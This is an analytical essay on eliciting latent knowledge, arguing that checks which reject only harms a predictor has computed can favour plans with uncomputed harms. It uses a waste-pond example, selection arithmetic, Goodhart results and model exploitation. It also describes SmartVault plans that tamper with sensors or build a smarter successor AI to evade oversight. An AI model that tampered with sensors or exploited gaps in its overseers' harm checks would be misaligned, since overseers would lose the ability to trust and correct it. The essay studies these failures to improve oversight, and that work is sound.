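# Selection toward AI plans whose harmful consequences the predictor never works out

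## What a guarantee limited to computed harms promises

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the AI safety problem of getting a trained model to report what it knows, including what its visible outputs do not show. A solution could be used to check plans for safety. An AI system drafts many plans, a predictive model forecasts what each would lead to, and people ask the model which harms it foresees. They throw out every plan with a foreseen harm and let the system choose among the rest. This check can only catch harms that the model has worked out, so it misses any that the model could have worked out but did not. A legal rule that punishes only knowing wrongdoing can reward people for not finding things out, and this check might likewise favor plans whose harms the model never examined.

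### The vault and the honest reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The AI system that runs the actuators is built around a learned model, the predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure, the planner, tries many sequences. People judge the forecast footage, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the planner picks the sequence whose footage scores best.

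Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people judge the footage instead of the actions. But a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, yields footage as good as one that stops a thief. The predictor forecasts this footage correctly, so its internal computation must somehow reflect the swap. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation of what is going on and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

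Training a reporter to be honest is the hard part, because people can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels equally well. The direct translator puts the predictor's model of events into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. Researchers still frame the problem this way, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals when it offered prizes for training methods, and its *ELK prize results* give counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

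Suppose, though, that somebody succeeds and the reporter is a direct translator. The prize post illustrates the benefit with two worlds that produce identical camera footage. In the first, the diamond is safe; in the second, a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator answers "yes" to the question about the pedestal in both worlds, while a direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. The direct translator can distinguish them because the predictor's internal state differs between the two worlds.

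### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues compare a proposed solution with the same model trained without a reporter. The version with the reporter must run in about the same time and, when nobody asks it a question, do about as well on its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When somebody does ask a question, it must give an answer that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer.

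The guarantee depends on what "know" means, and they have no formal definition of it. They use seven informal signs of knowledge to judge whether a counterexample is convincing. First, the question concerns something definite in the world, and the two competing answers are far apart. Second, that thing has observable effects that people roughly understand. Third, the model understands how people use the relevant words. Fourth, the thing matters to the loss, so the best prediction would have been different if the thing had been different. Fifth, some feature of the model's computation tracks the thing reliably. Sixth, this tracking is part of why the model predicts well. Seventh, the feature helps the model on the particular input at issue, and not only in general.

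Two signs matter for a check on harms: whether the harm affects the predictor's loss, and whether the predictor has a feature that tracks it. Camera tampering shows both. If the predictor ignored the tampering, it would forecast an empty pedestal, the real footage would show a diamond, and training would correct the mistake. Over many such corrections, the predictor learns to compute whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter can then read the result.

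Christiano and colleagues do not offer the signs as necessary conditions, so a fact without them might still count as known in some looser sense, but it would be of little use to a reporter. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and such a map needs something in the AI's model to start from. Christiano and colleagues accept that if a human operator hides some tampering so well that the predictor misses it too, the direct translator will also answer wrongly.

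### The pond behind the factory

Suppose a factory's managers want to spend less on waste. The planner compares trucking the liquid waste to a licensed plant, filtering it on site, switching to another solvent, and storing the waste in an unlined pond dug behind the loading yard. The predictor, trained on records from many such sites, forecasts invoices, meter readings, camera images and inspection results for the next twelve months, and the planner looks for the scheme with the lowest forecast cost. The training data included soil surveys, because soil affects the price of digging, and solvent chemistry, because it affects the price of treatment.

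The missing inference is short and can be illustrated with made-up but ordinary figures. The site sits on sand with a conductivity of 20 meters a day, the water table falls 1 meter for every 100 meters of distance, and pores take up 30% of the sand's volume. Groundwater then moves at 20 × 0.01 / 0.3, or about 0.67 meters a day. The nearest drinking wells are 500 meters down the slope. If the solvent neither clings to the sand nor breaks down on the way, it reaches the wells after about 750 days, a little over two years.

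The predictor has all of these figures in usable form but never combines them to compute the harm. No invoice, meter reading or camera image in the next twelve months depends on the result, so computing it would not lower the predictor's loss, and training does not encourage it.

If someone asks whether the pond will hurt anybody, an honest reporter may well answer "no". That answer is false, but it meets the success condition because the predictor hasn't worked out anything that would make "yes" the better answer. The direct translator gives the same answer about a second pond, dug over clay thick enough to hold the solvent for centuries. The predictor's internal state has different soil entries for the two sites, but no part of it represents poisoned wells at either. A reporter might happen to work out whether the wells will be poisoned if someone asks about them specifically, but the condition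 doesn't require this, and the limit on running time leaves little room to do it for every consequence of every plan.

The vault has a milder version of the same gap. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if the theft can go unnoticed. Once the camera is rigged, the rest of the footage is settled. They also remark, in another context, that a predictor has no reason to compute further once it has its predicted video. Together, these points suggest that a predictor that saves computation might never work out whether the theft takes place. But the rigging still affects the forecast, so anyone who asks about tampering gets a truthful "yes" and can reject the plan on that ground. No such question would expose the problem with the pond, because its first year really is uneventful.

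"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" accepts this limit deliberately. It aims for narrow elicitation, which means finding out whether reassuring sensor readings have an ordinary history (people look well because they are well) or a strange one (someone has replaced the people with actors, or the camera feed with a recording). The paper says there is a good chance that this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely, since people whom an AI keeps safe can settle harder questions later. It acknowledges that narrow elicitation cannot tell random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people do not understand. The pond passes the narrow test without any deception, because the year's readings have an ordinary history.

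Whether the predictor computes a given harm therefore depends on what it has to forecast. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates the diamond example with a system that predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. Nothing that first appears in the second hour can affect that system's loss. If the factory's predictor had been trained to forecast three years of readings from test wells, the contamination would have affected its loss, and it would probably have learned to compute it. Few sites have such wells, and asking the predictor about an imaginary one is a poor substitute. An Alignment Research Center post on hypothetical sensors considers describing a nonexistent sensor to a predictor and asking for the sensor's readings. The predictor may well infer that something odd has happened to the dataset. To give the intended answer, it would have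 to reason about an impossible situation, which no other question had required.

### Computed, uncomputed and underivable harms

A computed harm is one that the predictor has worked out, so an honest reporter could state it. An uncomputed harm is one that the predictor could derive from what it has learned but has not. An underivable harm is one that the predictor could not derive from what it has learned, however long it ran. An honest reporter makes possible the computed-conclusions guarantee, which is the promise that people will hear of every computed harm. The guarantee does not cover uncomputed or underivable harms.

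The pond over sand is an uncomputed harm. It would be an underivable one if the ground were solid clay but an earlier owner had laid an unrecorded drain from that spot to the wells. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of how many facts language models store, uses facts of this type, which nobody can derive from other known facts. One of its examples is a founding year. A model can narrow the year to about 500 plausible ones, but picking the right one takes roughly nine more bits of information, which must come from outside. Similarly, the predictor could derive from general knowledge a small chance that an old industrial site has forgotten pipes, but it could not derive that this drain exists.

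Some harms are derivable in principle, but only by a computation too difficult to run in practice. Christiano and colleagues mention an encrypted message, whose contents may be fixed by the ciphertext yet prohibitively hard to recover. It makes sense to count a harm as uncomputed, rather than underivable, only if the people doing the check could feasibly run the computation that would expose it. The boundary then moves as computing gets cheaper, which seems right because operators with faster machines have less excuse for missing a harm.

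The main thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves no room for uncomputed harms, which may be why the paper gives them little attention. It models the predictor as a Bayes net, a web of variables joined by probabilistic links. The predictor fixes the variables it has observed and computes the joint distribution of all the others. If "solvent in the wells" is one of the variables, it gets a probability whether or not the forecast needs it. The paper describes this model as a simplification. Exact inference in a large net is intractable, and according to the paper, a realistic predictor would probably approximate it and mix in shortcuts and rules of thumb. An approximate predictor can leave some variables uncomputed.

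Language models can fail to draw even very short inferences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied models that had memorized simple facts about people. The models could give a person's birth date, or name someone's closest friend, with 97% accuracy, but they failed when asked for the birth date of someone's closest friend, at least when they had to answer in a single pass through the network. Training text that already combined such facts helped the models answer new questions, but only about people who appeared in that text.

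*Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that large models still had this difficulty, even when the facts were in the input and the model only had to follow one link to find a birth year. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over the other models disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a network that did learn to combine two facts. When they trained it to predict every token, as language models are trained, this ability appeared and then declined, although the network could still recall both facts.

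Sometimes the derivation stops halfway. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the network retrieves the linking item (such as the friend's name) but its later layers don't use it. A predictor like this might work out how fast the groundwater moves and go no further. An honest reporter could then tell the managers the speed, but they would still hear nothing about the wells.

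All of this evidence comes from trivia questions, put to models much smaller than the largest now in use and often with no chance to write out intermediate steps. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) cites earlier work that reports writing out the steps can help. In that paper's own tests, though, models answered both halves of a question correctly but got the whole question wrong in up to 18% of cases. Trained networks therefore do leave some conclusions uncomputed, but tests on facts such as birthdays can't show how many of a real plan's harms would be among them.

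### The question about selection

A check that rejects every plan with a computed harm passes the harmless plans, and the only harmful plans it passes are those whose harms the predictor did not or could not work out. This is true by definition, so it would hold even if the check had only good effects.

To tell whether selecting on "no computed harm" favors plans with uncomputed harms, we have to compare the share of such plans among those the planner chooses with a baseline. The baseline can be their share among all the plans considered, or their share among the plans the planner would have chosen with no check. The two baselines can give different answers, and the second better shows the effect of the check itself.

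The factory could also burn the solvent in the yard, which costs less than the pond. The predictor forecasts coughing workers on camera and a failed inspection. Without a check, the planner chooses burning if the fine is small enough. With one, the check rules out burning and the pond ranks first. The pond is cheap because it omits the lining and treatment that would have kept the solvent out of the ground, and that omission also causes its harm. The planner can choose the pond without any information about the wells, because it only compares the costs of the plans that pass the check.

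## The arithmetic of choosing plans through an incomplete harm check

Suppose the factory's planner drafts 1,000 waste schemes, and 100 of them would hurt somebody. The predictor works out the harm in 90 of those 100, and the operators reject those 90. The other 10 pass the check along with the 900 safe schemes. Of the 910 schemes left, 10, or about 1.1%, are harmful.

In general, let h be the share of drafted plans that are harmful, and let c be coverage, the share of harmful plans whose harm the predictor works out. The check rejects a fraction hc of all drafts and passes the remaining 1 − hc. Harmful plans that pass make up a fraction h(1 − c) of all drafts, so the harm rate among the plans that pass is

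h(1 − c) / (1 − hc).

If 10% of plans are harmful (h) and the check catches 90% of those (c), then 0.01 / 0.91, or 1.1%, of the plans that pass are harmful. The formula does not depend on why the predictor missed a harm, so harms it did not compute and harms it could not derive both count toward 1 − c.

The harm rate never exceeds h. It equals h times (1 − c) / (1 − hc), and this fraction is at most 1 because hc is at most c. The effect is easier to see in odds, because the check multiplies the odds of harm by 1 − c. In the example, odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 90.

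All this assumes that the check passes every safe plan. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general formula for verifiers, which are programs that accept or reject a model's answers and sometimes reject correct ones. Applied to plans, the formula multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − c)/t, where t is the share of safe plans that pass. The check raises the harm rate only if it passes harmful plans more often than safe ones. With 90% coverage, it would have to reject more than 90% of the safe plans, which an honest reporter on a decent predictor would not do.

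A check with good coverage can still leave a high harm rate if most of the drafts are harmful. If a task is so hard that 99% of drafts would hurt somebody, 91% of the plans that pass are harmful with the same 90% coverage. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies a formula of the same form to mathematics problems. In its experiment, problems were grouped by how many attempts a model needed before any answer passed the verifier, and human experts then rechecked a sample of the passing answers. More of these answers were wrong on the problems that had needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports the same trend for programs that pass their tests and explains it by the mix of tasks. Easy tasks get a correct solution within a few attempts, so the late passes come mostly from hard ones. If the operators reject forty plans in a row and the forty-first passes,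 they should suspect that h is much higher than 10% for this task.

### Picking the plan with the highest score

The planner picks the best-scoring of the 910 schemes, here the one with the lowest forecast cost, rather than one at random. The effect on safety therefore depends on how scores relate to harm. Let n be the number of plans the planner drafts before the check.

If harmful plans score no better and no worse than safe ones, the score carries no information about harm, so the chosen plan is harmful 1.1% of the time whether the planner compares ten plans or a million.

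At the other extreme, every harmful plan outscores every safe one, so the planner chooses a harmful plan whenever at least one passes the check. Each draft has a 1% chance of being harmful and passing, so the chance that none of n drafts does is 0.99^n, and the chance of a harmful choice is 1 − 0.99^n. With coverage fixed at 90%, that chance is 9.6% for 10 drafts, 63% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000.

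Most real searches would fall somewhere in between. Iyengar compares picking at random from the accepted candidates with picking the top scorer. Random picking can't raise accuracy above the group's average, however many candidates the system draws. When the system picks the top scorer, its accuracy approaches that of candidates at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average. Iyengar treats which it is as an empirical question.

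Suppose, as a made-up example, that the scores of safe plans follow a normal distribution, and the scores of harmful plans follow the same distribution shifted up by one standard deviation. Among plans that pass the check and score 3 standard deviations above the safe average, 12% are harmful. About one safe plan in 740 scores that high. At 5 standard deviations, which one safe plan in 3.5 million reaches, half are harmful. A modest advantage for harmful plans therefore raises the risk, but much more slowly than in the extreme case.

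Harmful schemes could also be at a disadvantage. If they tend to cause spills and stoppages within the forecast year, they cost more on average, and a longer search makes the choice safer. But a longer search makes the choice riskier if most harmful schemes resemble the pond.

### The same search without the check

We can isolate the effect of the check by running the search twice on the same list of scored drafts, once with the check and once without. If the check never rejects a safe plan, a safe top scorer wins both times. If the top scorer is harmful, the check either removes it, which gives a safe plan a chance to win, or misses it, and it still wins. Adding such a check therefore cannot turn a safe choice into a harmful one.

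However, it can replace a plan whose harm the predictor computed with one whose harm the predictor missed. The table below shows how often this matters when every harmful plan outscores every safe one and missed harms are no more common among high-scoring harmful plans than among low-scoring ones.

| Plans drafted | Harmful choice, no check | Missed harm chosen, no check | Harmful choice, with check (always a missed harm) |
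|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | over 99.9% |

With 100 drafts, the check lowers the chance of choosing a harmful plan from near certainty to 63%. But it also raises the chance of choosing a plan whose harm it misses from 10% to 63%, because it removes harmful plans that would otherwise have been chosen, and harmful plans it misses are chosen instead. This happened at the factory when the operators ruled out burning and the pond ranked first.

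Whether the exchange is a good one depends on how much worse missed harms are than computed ones. Suppose a computed harm does 1 unit of damage and a missed harm does 2, say because the solvent spreads for two years before anyone tests a well. With 100 drafts, the unchecked search then causes 1.1 units of damage on average and the checked search causes about 1.27, so the check increases the expected damage even though it makes harm rarer. With 10 drafts, missed harms would have to be about 19 times as bad as computed ones for the check to increase the expected damage.

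The comparison also assumes that people search equally hard with and without the check. If they trust the check and let the planner run longer, the extra search can cancel the check's benefit. In the extreme case, choosing the best of 11 checked drafts is slightly riskier than taking a single unchecked draft at random (10.5% against 10%). The comparison assumes fixed coverage too, although training against a check might lower it.

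### When the predictor catches some harms better than others

So far every harmful plan has had the same chance of detection. Now suppose that 5% of drafts are harmful in simple ways, with coverage of 99%, and 5% are harmful in convoluted ways, with coverage of 50%. Out of 10,000 drafts, the check passes 9,000 safe plans, 5 plans with simple harms and 250 with convoluted ones. Plans with convoluted harms make up half of the harmful plans before the check and about 98% of those that pass it.

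The planner drafts the same plans as before, but the check removes nearly all of the simple harms, so almost all the accidents that remain involve convoluted ones. Someone who investigated every accident might wrongly conclude that the planner had learned to hide things. Convoluted harms also become rarer, falling from 5% of all drafts to 2.7% of the plans that pass, and the overall harm rate drops from 10% to 2.8%.

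So the check lowers the rate of harm but also changes the kind of harm. The rate rises only if the search favors the harmful plans that pass the check. If every harmful plan outscores every safe one, the planner chooses a harmful plan 92% of the time with 100 drafts, and the harm is nearly always convoluted.

High-scoring plans could be harder to check, for instance because saving a lot of money takes a complicated scheme. Average coverage then overstates coverage among the top plans. Suppose that half of the top-scoring drafts are harmful and the check's coverage of them is only 50%. One in three of the top plans that pass is then harmful. A team that measured coverage on a random sample of drafts could get 90% and not notice the problem.

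Adding a second check helps only if it catches harms the first one missed. Two checks that each cover 90% of harms and miss plans independently would together cover 99% and bring the harm rate down to about 0.1%. But verifiers often miss the same errors. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges. If both checks query the same predictor, they will both miss the harms it never computed.

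### The optimizer's curse

The planner's scores are estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, consider someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to come first if its estimate is too high.

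*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the chosen option's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, averages zero or more. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error is at least as large. Which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so that option's error averages zero.

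When all the options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for 3 options and 1.54 for 10. It is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. In a published correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that disappointment shrinks more slowly as these differences grow than their paper had shown. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

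An incomplete harm check breaks one of the assumptions, because a missed harm can only make a plan look better than it is. If a missed harm does $1 million of damage, the average passing plan is overrated by about $11,000 even before anyone chooses between the plans. In the extreme case where harmful plans score highest, the chosen plan is overrated on average by about $96,000 with 10 drafts and $634,000 with 100.

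*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) extends the result to systems that test changes to themselves and keep only those that appear to help. Suppose a change does harm of size e, and the system measures its effect with normal noise whose standard deviation is also e. The measurement is right on average, but the system accepts the change only when the noise makes it look helpful. In those cases, the measurement is too favorable by about 1.53e on average, so the change appears to improve the system by about half of e while making it worse by e. A pass-or-fail filter can therefore create a bias even without comparing candidates, and the bias grows when most proposals are harmful.

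The usual remedy for the curse is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls the high scores down. Smith and Winkler show that this removes the average disappointment if the prior is right, though Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. If the factory's operators consider all the schemes equally uncertain, however, the adjustment lowers every forecast saving by the same proportion and the pond still comes first. To change the choice, they need some idea of which plans are more likely to contain a missed harm.

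### Objectives that leave something out

In the optimizer's curse, errors are random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how an objective that omits something people value can cause harm systematically. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and more of each is better, but resources limit how much they can have. The optimizer's objective, or proxy, includes only some of these attributes.

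If an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimizer can lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This improves the proxy score, so the optimizer has not yet reached a final state. Any final state must therefore have every omitted attribute at its minimum.

One of the paper's examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, and the minimum for the other two is zero, the optimizer ends with about 7.1 of each counted attribute and none of the others, which lowers the total to about 14.

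Their main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. One condition is that moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level, which typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The other is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. To prove the theorem, they consider the states people would still find acceptable and take the one with the best proxy score. The optimizer can always beat that score by giving up a little more of the omitted attribute, so a complete optimization must end in a state people would find unacceptable.

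Clean groundwater is an omitted attribute in the factory's forecast, and the lining is the resource that the planner frees by giving up clean groundwater. The harm check turns each harm that the predictor works out into a limit that the planner can't cross, but the planner can still trade away anything whose loss the predictor never works out. Such trades give a reason to expect harmful plans to score well, which the formula for the harm rate does not.

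The theorem is about the limit of complete optimization, though, and a factory choosing among a few hundred schemes may stop long before that. In the content example, utility rises before it falls. The model also requires a trade-off. A planner would gain nothing by polluting the groundwater if it could be kept clean without giving up anything else.

Later work has extended the result to more accurate objectives. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a proxy that agrees with human values on all but a small share of possible states. If no state is perfect by human standards, one mistake is enough for catastrophe, because it could give the worst state the highest score. In the paper's example, a railroad junction has two switches, and the proxy ranks three of the four settings correctly but scores the fourth, which makes the trains crash,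 highest. The paper also shows that a proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to bad outcomes if it weighs them against each other differently than people do. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) also examines when maximizing a proxy does harm, and treats this as a problem for applied decision theory in general.

Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but don't estimate how likely training is to produce one. They admit that some of the proxies in their proofs are not very natural. For a harm check, the junction corresponds to a list of plans where the check misses exactly one harmful plan and that plan has the top score. An exhaustive search would find that plan, but a planner that drafts a hundred plans out of billions would probably never draft it.

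*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capability is limited enough, even a proxy with little information can improve on the present state of affairs. Cross and colleagues likewise favor designs with less optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of the options.

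### Heavy tails

The harm done by strong selection also depends on how extreme the errors in the scores can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write a score U as the sum of true value V and an error X, and study how keeping only the options with very high U affects V. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

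The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is heavy-tailed, true value has a much lighter tail, and the two are independent, then as the required score rises, the average true value of the options that reach it falls back to the average of all options. This happens because the score is the sum of true value and error, and a very high score almost always comes from a very large error and an ordinary true value. "Catastrophic" here means that optimizing does no better than picking at random, not that it does worse.

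The result reverses when the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently light tail. Enormous errors are then so rare that a very high score is better evidence of high value, and if true value has no upper bound, it rises without limit as the required score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly summarizes related work as showing that optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and gets progressively less useful as the error's tail becomes heavier than the goal's.

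Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They used both models to score 30,000 random sequences of text, and one of them to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. This suggests that the errors in those models are light-tailed, although samples of this size provide little evidence about the rare answers that a strong optimizer might find.

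Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only for options of ordinary quality. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary options with large positive errors, so selection again achieves nothing.

Missed harms always involve this kind of dependence. Let B be a plan's forecast benefits and D its missed damage. The plan's true value is B − D and the error in its score is D, so its score is B. Even huge missed damage does not raise the score. If damage is heavy-tailed, selecting for high B still won't favor plans with more missed damage unless plans with more forecast benefits also tend to have more of it. The heavy-tail theorem requires errors that raise the score independently of true value, so it does not apply directly to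 the check.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and give a formula for the case where true value and error follow a joint normal distribution. Applied to missed damage, the formula implies that if each extra dollar of forecast benefit brings, on average, k dollars of extra missed damage, it adds 1 − k dollars of true value. With k = 0.4, a stronger search still gains 60 cents of true value for each extra dollar of forecast benefit. With k = 1.5 it would lose 50 cents, although Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem excludes that case by assuming that true value varies more than the error does. The normal distribution also fits missed damage only roughly, since damage can't be negative.

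They also construct a heavy-tailed example where large errors go with low true value. Stronger selection then drives true value to its minimum, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that it only returns to average when errors are independent. The decline is faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one might expect from the independent case.

For the factory, k depends on where the savings come from. If the planner saves money by finding a shorter route for the trucks, k is close to zero and a longer search is mostly good. If it saves money by leaving out linings, filters and inspections meant to prevent later harm, k could well be above 1. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a related problem model exploitation, in which a planner finds and uses mistakes in its own model.

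## Searching for plans against a fixed predictor

A planner can exploit a mistake in its predictor without detecting it. A simple planner changes part of a plan, checks the new score and keeps the change if the score has improved. This procedure can also settle on a plan whose harm the predictor never works out, even if the predictor never changes and nothing in the planner represents harm.

### How a search removes a precaution

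In this example, which uses made-up prices, the factory's search starts from a cautious design for a waste pond with a fence, a roof, a plastic liner and leak detectors in the soil. The forecast cost is $400,000. The planner tries leaving out one item at a time. Without the fence, the predictor forecasts that a worker will fall in, and the check rejects the design. Without the roof, rain fills the pond, and pumping it out costs more than omitting the roof saves. Without the liner, solvent reaches the detectors within weeks, and the predictor forecasts alarms and a fine. The planner therefore keeps all three items.

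Then the planner leaves out the detectors. They would never have gone off with the liner in place, so the forecast changes only in cost, which falls by $25,000. The planner keeps this change and tries leaving out the liner again. With no detector readings to forecast, the predictor doesn't need to work out where the solvent goes. The cost falls by another $90,000, and the search ends with an unlined pond for $285,000.

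At each step the planner only compared two forecasts, although to an accident investigator this would look like someone disabling an alarm before cutting a corner. The planner kept the precautions whose absence made the forecast worse and dropped the others. If the pond had been over thick clay, the same steps would have dropped an unnecessary liner. How often such a search does harm therefore depends on how many precautions in a typical plan guard against something the forecast leaves out.

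### Losing track of the diamond

Training corrects a predictor only when its forecasts are wrong, so the predictor can save computation by not distinguishing between situations that will look the same from now on.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) presents evidence that trained networks do merge situations in this way. The researchers started with a network trained on a million Othello games to predict the next move, then trained it further to output the whole board. The network tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. In one example, the board it produced contained errors but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that agents can take irreversible wrong actions when their models merge distinct states, such as two slightly different kitchen layouts.

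In Othello, a difference between two boards can matter again a few moves later. *Is ELK enough?* (Shimi, Flint, Wentworth and Miles, 2022) describes plans for the SmartVault after which the difference never matters again. These plans tamper with every sensor in a way the sensors can't detect, then feed them whatever they would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. As long as the false feed stays on, anything can happen in the vault without changing the sensor readings.

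Their "lazy" predictor starts with one variable for the diamond. Once the false feed is on, the real diamond can't affect any forecast, but the predictor still has to forecast the simulated diamond, which behaves just as the real one would have if left alone. Reusing the same variable for the simulated diamond takes the least computation. A direct translator then reads that variable and answers that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief has taken the real one.

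A search could easily find such a plan. The false feed guarantees perfect footage, so once it is on, guarding the diamond no longer improves the score. If the score includes even a small penalty for running the actuators, the highest-scoring plan leaves the diamond unguarded.

Asking "Has anyone tampered with the sensors?" would expose the plan, as it would with the robber who rigs the camera. This is because the predictor can reuse its diamond variable only if it has worked out that the sensors will stay under false control.

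That question may fail in their other example, where the plan builds a successor AI that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can forecast that the sensors will show what they would have shown if the AI had never acted, even though it can't forecast what the successor will do. Shimi and colleagues compare this to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where you can predict that you will lose but not what his next move will be. A lazy predictor would stop modeling the vault once the successor existed, so it might never work out whether anyone tampers with the sensors. To expose this plan, somebody would have to ask whether it builds an AI that could tamper with them.

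The predictor is not capable enough to forecast what the successor does with the diamond, so that may be an underivable harm. But the predictor has computed that the plan builds such a successor, which is reason enough to reject the plan.

In both examples people ask a plain question about a diamond, get a useless answer, and have to ask about something less direct. Shimi and colleagues worry that there may be many more such cases and that nobody has a complete list of the questions people would need to ask. They argue that a worst-case analysis can't rule out a lazy predictor, because it would be efficient and accurate, but they don't claim that such predictors are likely.

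The examples also assume that the reporter has no access to the planner. In the comments on the post, Shimi accepted this limit, and commenters disagreed about whether a planner could exploit something that no part of the system represents. Access to the planner would not help in the factory example, because the planner there holds only costs.

In that case, thinking of the right question isn't enough either, because answering "Where will the solvent be in two years?" would take a new calculation.

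### Side effects outside the model's vocabulary

Older planning systems face a related problem. In symbolic planning, a model describes the world as a list of facts that can be true or false, and each action changes some of them. People used to write the model and the goal together, so the goal usually covered the facts that mattered. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that the goal will cover those facts less often when the model is learned from data. They define a side effect as any change a plan causes in the real world that the goal did not prescribe.

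They list six ways in which a goal can fail to rule out a bad side effect. In three of them, the person who writes the goal doesn't think of the side effect, doesn't know that the model has a term for it, or expects the system to apply common sense. The model can still represent the harm in these three cases, so an honest reporter might catch it. The person may also misunderstand what one of the model's terms refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".

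In the other two cases, the fault is in the model itself. It may be unable to describe the side effect, or it may be able to describe it but show it as impossible. In an example from earlier work by Klassen and others, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The researchers' hand-built model included facts about which squares have oil on them, so a planner could find a route where the truck cleans up a few squares. If the model had no facts about oil, every route to the factory would look equally clean. If it had those facts but showed the truck as leak-free, even a goal that forbade oil spills would not prevent a spill.

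We can call a predictor wrong if it forecasts something that will not happen, and silent about a harm if its forecasts come true but it has reached no conclusion about the harm. The truck model with no facts about oil, the lazy predictors and the factory predictor are all silent, while the model that treats the truck as leak-free is wrong. A predictor may be silent about a harm because it hasn't computed it, as at the factory, or because it can't derive it, as when a model has no term for oil and so can't predict an oil spill.

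Klassen and colleagues wrote a position paper and report no experiment. They also see an advantage in learned models, since a large general-purpose model may have terms for side effects that its users never thought of. They recommend training models to learn more of an action's effects than a particular goal requires.

### What it means for a planner to exploit its model

The usual test for model exploitation compares the return (total reward) that a model predicts for a plan with the return the plan actually earns. This test can reveal that a prediction was wrong, but not that the model left out a harmful consequence. For example, the unlined pond costs exactly $285,000 in its first year, as forecast, so the test shows no gap.

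*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea to control research in the 1990s. The name became common after work by Ha and Schmidhuber in 2018 and by Janner and colleagues in 2019. The paper defines a model as exploitable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality.

It then proves that this is nearly unavoidable when a planner can adjust its policy slightly in every direction. If some small adjustment raises a policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the model and reality rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If no adjustment does this, the model must either rank every policy correctly or treat all policies as equally good.

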